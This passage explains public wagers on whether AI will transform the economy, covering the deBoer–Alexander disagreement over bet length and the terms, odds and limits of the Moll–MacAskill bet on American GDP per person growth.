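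*Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (TBPN Digest, 2026) reports that Alexander proposed a ten-year term in reply and that the two had not yet agreed on a bet. deBoer called the longer term a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. That would be fair if Alexander had predicted mass unemployment within three years, but deBoer's main example of someone who had was Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a bet with Alexander can't test Amodei's forecast. Alexander's longer term fits the probabilities he published that June, which gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2027.

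### The Moll–MacAskill bet

In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on a bet that needs only one number. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms:

- MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per person, after inflation, is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter up to one year earlier.
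- MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Three other people joined on the same terms, which brought the totals to $60,000 and $240,000.
- The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the official source for American GDP. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate for the quarter decides.
- The payments rise with consumer prices, but nobody has to hand over money in advance.

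At these odds, the break-even probability is 20% for MacAskill's side and 80% for Moll's. GDP per person takes about seven years to rise by 15% at ordinary growth of 2% a year, so a normal boom couldn't win the bet for MacAskill. Measuring from the previous peak also prevents a win through a rebound from a deep recession. Another clause counts only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

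These terms are far clearer than deBoer's, but the high threshold makes a win for Moll hard to interpret. If GDP per person grew by 10% a year from 2028 to 2033, it would rise by about 77% in six years. That would be a huge change, but Moll would still win because growth never reached 15% in a single year. A series of smaller bets at 4%, 8% and 15% would distinguish an ordinary economy from one that AI had transformed more gradually.
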